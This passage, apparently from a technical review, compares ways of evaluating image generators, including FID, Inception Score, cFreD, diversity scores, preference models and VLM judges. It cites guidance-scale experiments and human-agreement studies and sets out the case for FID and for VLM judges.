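GPT-4o's individual answers were fairly reliable, matching the majority of three people 90.2% of the time on 1,000 images. On 1,800 pictures of cakes, agreement was 99.5% for SDXL-Turbo but only 88% for the older SD-1.4. Such errors can raise the diversity score. If every cake is round but the judge calls one in ten square, and there are four possible shapes, the score is 0.23 instead of 0. Part of SD-1.4's apparent variety may therefore come from GPT-4o's mistakes.

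Rassin and colleagues tested 12 generators on 100 objects and 405 questions, with 60,000 images per generator. SD-1.4 scored 0.64 for diversity, SDXL 0.59 and FLUX.1-dev 0.47. The scores fell to 0.53, 0.46 and 0.32 when they measured each prompt separately, because changes of situation between prompts no longer added variety. Larger models tended to produce less diverse images (Spearman correlation −0.84), but the models also differed in design and training data, so size may not be the cause.

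A score of 1 isn't always a sensible goal, since most bananas are yellow. LAION's photographs scored only 0.64 to 0.65 when their captions mentioned an object without describing the attribute being measured. Three Stable Diffusion models scored 0.62 to 0.68 on the same captions, so the models' limited variety largely reflects their training data.

The paper also compares FID and recall with a version of GRADE that measures how far the answers for generated images are from those for LAION photographs. FID's correlation with this distance was between 0 and 0.12, and recall's was between −0.15 and −0.20. A large distance and a low recall both indicate poor coverage, so recall's negative correlation shows very weak agreement, although Rassin and colleagues treat it as a sign of disagreement.

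GRADE can also disagree with feature-based measures of variety within a prompt. In *Composing People Together*, Peng, Hariharan and Averbuch-Elor (2026) compared nine ways of generating scenes with several people, using five images per prompt. For short prompts, the Spearman correlation between GRADE and average DINOv2 distance was 0.40. SDXL scored higher than CreatiLayout on DINOv2 distance (0.62 vs. 0.54) but lower on GRADE (0.39 vs. 0.55). They warn that visible defects from repeated editing can raise feature-based diversity scores without making the scenes more varied. They asked people about prompt alignment but not diversity, so their study can't show which measure is right.

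### What people count as diverse

Albuquerque and colleagues first found that people, too, need a specific question to judge diversity. They made test sets with known answers, such as roses in eight colours and eight kinds of red flower. The roses are the more diverse set if the question is about colour. When people weren't told which attribute mattered, they gave the intended answer for only 26.7% of comparisons between sets of eight images. That isn't really a failure of perception, because the red flowers are also diverse, in kind rather than colour.

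Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 53.3%. Accuracy reached 77.9% when people also had to count the different colours, materials or other values in each set before choosing. With sets of only four images, naming the attribute alone gave 82.5% accuracy. Some remaining errors came from the test itself. People counted only three or four materials in a set of chairs that was supposed to show eight, because some of the materials looked alike.

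The main study used 86 combinations of object and attribute, such as the colour of an apple or the material of a coffee cup. For each pair of eight-image sets, five people chose the more diverse set or called the two equally diverse. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best of the five generators. This result is compatible with FLUX.1-dev's low GRADE score because the studies used different versions of Flux and compared them with different generators.

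The researchers then tested the Vendi Score against these judgements, leaving out sets that people had judged equally diverse. The score picked the more diverse set about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to about 80% when people's counts differed by more than four, as they did in about a quarter of the data. The score was poor at recognising equally diverse sets, whichever features it used.

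The choice of features mattered less than expected. On the test sets with known answers, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs did best, while Inception-v3 did poorly. On the generators' images, all the networks performed similarly, and Inception-v3 was among the best on the pairs with large differences. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that a generator with low diversity usually produces nearly identical images, which Inception features can detect. These features work less well when one attribute varies and another stays the same, as in images of one animal against different backgrounds.

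For networks that accept text as well as images, asking about the relevant attribute was not consistently better than asking the unrelated question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", so the text seems to have had little effect on the features. The Vendi Score was still more useful for ranking generators than for comparing single sets. With the features tested, it never reversed a clear human preference between two generators, though it sometimes showed a difference where people had found none.

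Gemini did better when it was given both sets and told to count the values of the named attribute. Albuquerque and colleagues tried three versions of Gemini on the sets with known answers, and the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was more accurate than the human raters. Gemini and the raters disagreed mostly about architectural styles, which Gemini may recognize more accurately. However, the test covered only ten combinations of object and attribute, and it compared sets designed to show eight different values with sets designed to show one. Real generators usually differ much less, and the Vendi Score's accuracy also fell when differences were small.

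## Why the measures rank the same images differently

Changing the guidance strength of a single generator is enough to make the measures rank its images differently. The network and the prompts stay the same, so any difference comes from what each measure is sensitive to. Papers number guidance in two ways, and the scale below starts at 1 for no guidance, so a strength of w in the earlier formula is a scale of 1 + w.

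### FID and Inception Score on one ImageNet generator

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet images, each 128 pixels wide, for each guidance setting they tested. The table gives some of their results with 256 denoising steps.

| Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
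| 3 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID is best at a guidance scale of 1.3, probably because a little guidance removes many malformed images and not much variety. Above 1.3, the loss of variety worsens FID more than the extra fidelity improves it. The Inception Score is still rising at 5, the strongest setting in the test, because clear-cut images score higher and guidance produces more of them. The unguided images and those at a scale of 2 have similar FIDs, but their Inception Scores differ by a factor of 3.6.

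Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradients, so it might have improved FID and Inception Score just by fooling Inception-v3, which is also a classifier. Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance partly to rule this out. Their method uses no classifier and produced a similar trade-off between the two scores.

Other generators behave similarly. *SSG* (2026) tests a form of guidance for autoregressive models. Strengthening the guidance improved both FID and Inception Score at first, but then raised the Inception Score while making FID sharply worse. The Inception Score eventually stops rising too. For DiT-XL/2, *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports an Inception Score of 475 at a guidance scale of 4, 480 at about 8 and 465 at about 9.

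### Prompt alignment and preference

*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (Lee, Pak and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about faster sampling, reports a test that varied the guidance of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30,000 COCO captions. Lee and Pak later cited this test as a case where tuning a setting for the best FID can give the worst image quality according to the preference model ImageReward.

| Guidance scale | FID | CMMD | CLIP score | ImageReward |
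|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | 25.15 | −0.286 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | 25.69 | −0.092 |
| 4.5 | 10.64 | 0.548 | 25.94 | 0.007 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 26.11 | 0.072 |
| 6.5 | 13.22 | 0.577 | 26.23 | 0.116 |
| 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 26.30 | 0.148 |
| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 26.37 | 0.174 |

FID and ImageReward rank the seven settings in exactly opposite orders. FID is best at 2.5, the lowest setting tested, so its true minimum may lie even lower. CMMD, which uses CLIP features and a different formula, is best at 3.5, only one step higher. Scoring images one at a time, as ImageReward does, moves the best setting to the other end of the range. The CLIP score and ImageReward compare each image with its prompt and average the results, so they do not penalize images for becoming more alike.

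Lee and colleagues show images made at a guidance scale of 2.5 that lack detail or miss part of the prompt, which supports ImageReward's low score. But ImageReward can be misleading at high scales. *Guidance Matters* found that, for the text-to-image model SDXL, scores from ImageReward and HPSv2, another preference model, kept rising up to a scale of 20, even though the images became oversaturated. For "an astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score was 31.45 at a scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10 and 32.60 at 20.

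Part of this increase seems to come from colour alone. When the researchers changed the saturation of 20 real COCO photographs, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. People tend to like colourful pictures, so the models may have learned a real human preference and exaggerated it. The paper's evidence that the strongly guided images are worse consists mostly of examples rather than human ratings.

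On OneIG-Bench, which scores alignment and diversity separately, SDXL's alignment rose from 0.564 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 0.594 at 8, then barely changed between 8 and 10. Diversity fell at every step, from 0.440 at 5.5 to 0.417 at 8 and 0.404 at 10.

### When a new method is mostly stronger guidance

This bias can make a new sampling method look better than it is. *Guidance Matters* checks for it by comparing the method with ordinary guidance of equal strength, set by an effective guidance scale. To calculate that scale, the researchers take the difference between the method's noise prediction and the prediction without a prompt at each denoising step. They split this difference into a part parallel to ordinary guidance and a part perpendicular to it. The size of the parallel part determines the scale.

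One method, Z-Sampling, had a nominal scale of 5.5 but an effective scale of 13.5. Scored by HPSv2, its images beat those of ordinary guidance for 90% of prompts when ordinary guidance used 5.5, but only 74% when it used 13.5. The researchers also designed a method, TDG, to exploit the bias. It makes an additional prediction from a prompt with half the words blanked out, and they tuned its settings on HPSv2. TDG's win rate against ordinary guidance was 62% at the usual scale and 48% at the matched scale. By HPSv2 scores, Z-Sampling evidently does more than strengthen guidance, while TDG does not.

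The conflict with FID also depends on when the sampler applies guidance. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) tests this on COCO with a 740-million-parameter generator.

| Guidance | FID | CLIP score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.65 | 0.274 | 0.255 |
| Scale 8.5 throughout | 29.73 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Scale 8.5, except in the first fifth and last tenth of sampling | 19.65 | 0.297 | 0.273 |

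Applying guidance only in the middle of sampling gave by far the best FID and kept about 70% of the gain in HPSv2. One setting can therefore improve both scores over the unguided images, but it cannot achieve the best value of each.

Pokle and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the guidance strength at each step. The network had the highest HPSv2 score in their main comparison (0.283) but the worst FID (31.31). They attribute the poor FID partly to a mismatch between Inception features and human taste, and partly to their training, which rewarded a high CLIP score. The reward can't explain much of the poor FID, because FID was still 31.11 without the reward.

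### SDXL and its predecessors

The same disagreement appears in comparisons of different generators. When SDXL came out in 2023, its FID on COCO was worse than its predecessors', although people preferred its images.

A later comparison, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar result for one of those predecessors. It scored nine generators on 1,000 COCO prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best FID, 10.14, and SDXL had 10.31. But on a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of images, SDXL had the higher Elo rating, 890 to 752, which implies that people would prefer it to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in about 69% of comparisons.

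An FID gap of 0.17 on 1,000 images could easily be chance. It matters more that FID barely separates the nine generators, whose scores run only from 10.14 to 11.68. Their Elo ratings run from 664 to 1083, a gap at which the stronger generator should win 92% of the time. FLUX.1 dev had the highest Elo rating but came fifth on FID. These FIDs aren't comparable with those in other papers. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Koo and colleagues report 10.27 and Lee and colleagues report 68.2, both with 1,000 COCO prompts.

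### A Fréchet distance that includes the prompt

Koo and colleagues propose cFreD, which calculates a Fréchet distance for each prompt and averages the results. A test set usually has only one real image per prompt, too few to calculate a mean and covariance. cFreD therefore assumes that image and text features are jointly Gaussian, and uses the whole test set to estimate how the expected image features change with the text.

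Suppose a text feature is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and an image feature is +1 for pictures of dogs and −1 for pictures of cats. If half the prompts ask for each animal, a generator that always draws the wrong one still produces equal numbers of dogs and cats. The image feature then has mean 0 and variance 1 for both real and generated images, so FID is 0. But for each prompt, the real and generated values differ by 2, so cFreD is 2² = 4.

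Koo and colleagues compared the metrics with human preferences on three datasets. They report squared correlations, which don't show whether a metric agrees with those preferences or ranks the generators in the opposite order. The last column adds Spearman correlations calculated from the ranks they published for COCO.

| Metric | HPDv2 | PartiPrompts | COCO | COCO, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
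| FID | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.62 |
| CLIP score | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| CMMD | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.65 |
| cFreD | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| ImageReward | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| HPSv2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

A squared correlation doesn't show whether a measure agrees with people or ranks generators in the opposite order. On HPDv2, the CLIP score had a squared correlation of 0.63 with human preferences, but it ordered only 15.6% of pairs the way people did, so its ranking was close to the reverse of theirs. On COCO, FD-DINOv2 and cFreD had similar squared correlations (0.29 and 0.33), but FD-DINOv2 tended to favour the generators that people liked less.

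cFreD did best among the metrics not trained on human preferences, but the first two datasets are weak tests. For those, the reference set consisted of the image that people liked best for each prompt. A generator that people often preferred therefore supplied many of the reference images, and any distance to that set would tend to favour it. PartiPrompts has only four generators, and FID, FD-DINOv2, CMMD and cFreD all ranked them in the same order as people. Koo and colleagues also chose cFreD's networks from 1,849 combinations of image and text models, and studied the effects of that choice on PartiPrompts. The human ranking for HPDv2 is odd too. It puts GLIDE first, ahead of real photographs, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 ninth of ten.

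COCO is the fairest of the three because its references are real photographs and its generators are the most recent. On COCO, cFreD ordered 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 42% for FID and 81% for both ImageReward and HPSv2. The human ratings came from the public leaderboard, so people did not rate the same images that the metrics scored.

Koo and colleagues argue that statistical metrics will age better than preference models because they don't rely on human ratings, which go out of date. A preference model learns from the images that existed when people gave their ratings. It may misjudge images from newer generators, and tastes change, so it needs new ratings from time to time. It may also transfer poorly to aerial or medical images.

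Their own results don't support this argument. On the newest generators, two preference models trained on older images did better than cFreD. Between HPDv2 and COCO, the squared correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.33 for cFreD and from 0.70 to 0.08 for FID, but only from 0.71 to 0.69 for ImageReward. The reference images changed along with the generators, so age may not explain these falls. But a fixed formula can still become less useful when generated images stop resembling the reference photographs.

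Combining two older scores, FID and the CLIP score, did not solve the problem. Koo and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the two to the COCO results. The sum ordered 60% of pairs correctly on COCO but only 30% on HPDv2 with the same weights.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some measures describe a set and others a single image. Single-image scores can't register the variety that SDXL lost under stronger guidance.

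People also don't necessarily prefer the images that most resemble a reference set. On Koo and colleagues' COCO test, FID, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD all tended to rank the generators in the opposite order to leaderboard voters. The three metrics use different networks, but all compare images with the COCO photographs, which are ordinary snapshots. Voters choose the picture they like better, so a polished, carefully lit image can win the vote and still increase the measured distance from those photographs.

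Measures can also rank images differently because some use the prompt and others don't. In *Guidance Matters*, raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 15 increased HPSv2 from 28.5 to 29.3 on one set of prompts, but the score from an aesthetic predictor, which receives only the image, fell from 6.11 to 5.99. Stronger guidance can make an image match its prompt better but look worse, and a score that combines prompt match and image quality may not show the decline in quality.

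The features determine which differences affect the score, and in the 2023 study of 41 generators, the choice of features affected the rankings far more than the choice of distance did. But new features can't correct a poor choice of reference set, as FD-DINOv2's result on COCO suggests.

Some disagreements between the measures are only noise. Lee and colleagues report FIDs of 14.06 and 14.13 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same sampler, number of steps and guidance scale. That difference is about as large as the lead of their own sampling method over one of its competitors (14.17 against 14.24). Raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 8.5 changed FID by 0.77, about ten times as much, so noise doesn't explain the trend in the table.

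A developer can often find why the measures disagree by changing one thing at a time. Repeating the evaluation with new random seeds shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Scoring the same images with a second feature network tests whether the choice of features is a cause, and using a second set of reference photographs tests whether the reference set is.

### One flawless image or many imperfect ones

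Suppose two generators each make 50 images per class for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Generator A makes 50 copies of one flawless image per class. Generator B makes 50 different images per class, but a fifth of them have a defect, such as a distorted outline.

Inception Score ranks A above B. A gets the maximum of 1,000, like the repeating generator described earlier. Suppose the classifier is certain about B's defect-free images but divides its probability equally among four classes for each defective one. If its predictions still cover all the classes evenly, B scores 1,000 / 4^0.2, or about 758.

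FID ranks B far above A. Repeating images doesn't change their mean or covariance, so A's 50,000 images have the same FID as its 1,000 distinct ones. In Vashist and colleagues' tests with real photographs, FID was about 41,300 divided by the number of photographs. If A's images are as typical as random photographs, that rule gives an FID of about 41, although it may be inaccurate for so few images. B's FID depends on its defects, but even StyleGAN-XL, whose images people usually recognised as fake, had an FID of about 2 in the same tests.

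The pairwise judge sees one image from each generator and prefers A's whenever it notices a defect in B's. Suppose it misses a third of the defects and chooses at random when it notices none. A then wins 13% of comparisons because the judge notices a defect, plus half of the remaining 87%, for a total of about 57%. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't change the expected result, because the judge never sees two of A's images together and so can't compare them with each other.

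The diversity judge compares eight images of one class from each generator. For every class, it rates B higher because A's eight images are identical and B's are all different.

The ranking also depends on the type of defect. An extra finger might barely change FID and might not affect the classifier's confidence, in which case the generators would tie on Inception Score. The pairwise judge would then be the only one of the four measures likely to penalise it. Which generator is better depends on the use. A is better for a dictionary that needs one picture per word, and B is better for a designer who wants several ideas.

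### The question each measure answers

| Measure | Question | Uses real images | Uses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | Is a classifier confident about each image, and do its predictions vary? | No | No |
| FID | Do the Inception features have the same mean and covariance as those of the reference set? | Yes | No |
| FD-DINOv2, CMMD | How close is the set to the reference set in a newer network's features? | Yes | No |
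| cFreD | How close are the images to the reference images for similar prompts? | Yes | Yes |
| Recall, Chamfer-Coverage | How much of the reference set do the images reproduce? | Yes | No |
| VQAScore, Soft-TIFA | Does each image show what its prompt asked for? | No | Yes |
| ImageReward, HPSv2 | How much would the people who supplied the training ratings like this image? | No | Yes |
| Pairwise VLM judge | Which of two images better meets the written criteria? | No | Yes |
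| Vendi Score | About how many distinct images does the set contain? | No | No |

### The case for FID

FID can detect a loss of variety that single-image scores can't. A developer who tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward or the CLIP score alone would choose the strongest guidance in the test, even though FID rose with each increase in guidance. FID also detects the lack of variety in generator A, which a pairwise judge would rank first however many comparisons it made. This kind of collapse is a common risk in reinforcement learning.

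FID also takes little computation once the images exist. Inception-v3 is small by current standards and processes each image once, and the reference statistics are calculated only once. A pairwise judge that compares two generators on GenArena's 6,086 prompts, showing each pair of images in both orders, needs 12,172 requests to a much larger model. Comparing every pair of ten generators this way would take almost 550,000 requests.

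FID scores are repeatable because the weights of Inception-v3 are public and fixed. Anyone with the same images, reference set and code can reproduce a score years later. The two runs by Lee and colleagues differed by about 0.5%. FID has no rubric to reword, no position bias and no company that can withdraw the model. Its faults are well known because researchers have spent almost a decade finding them. FID remains useful for following a single training run, which is the use Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend.

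### The case for VLM judges

Most people who use a text-to-image model want a picture that matches their request, and a VLM judge can assess that match while FID can't. A developer can also find out what to fix by asking the judge separate questions about details such as the number of apples or the wording on a sign, whereas an FID of 14 doesn't identify specific errors.

A vision-language-model judge doesn't need reference photographs, so it can evaluate posters, drawings and imaginary scenes, for which no suitable set of real images may exist. It also avoids penalising a generator for producing pictures that are better composed than COCO snapshots. A developer can change the question to have the same model judge prompt alignment or lettering, or compare diversity if it receives whole sets of images.

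Judges also agree with people on rankings of recent text-to-image generators, where FID has the most trouble. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking in UniGenBench++ correlated at 0.96 with people's, while FID's ranking of nine generators on COCO correlated at −0.22 with the leaderboard's. The two tests covered different generators and asked people different questions, but the gap is very large. Judges can also improve as vision-language models improve. With open weights and a fixed prompt, a judge can be almost as reproducible as FID, and asking about each pair in both orders removes much of the position bias. The extra cost is easier to justify for a final comparison of a few generators than for every checkpoint of a training run.
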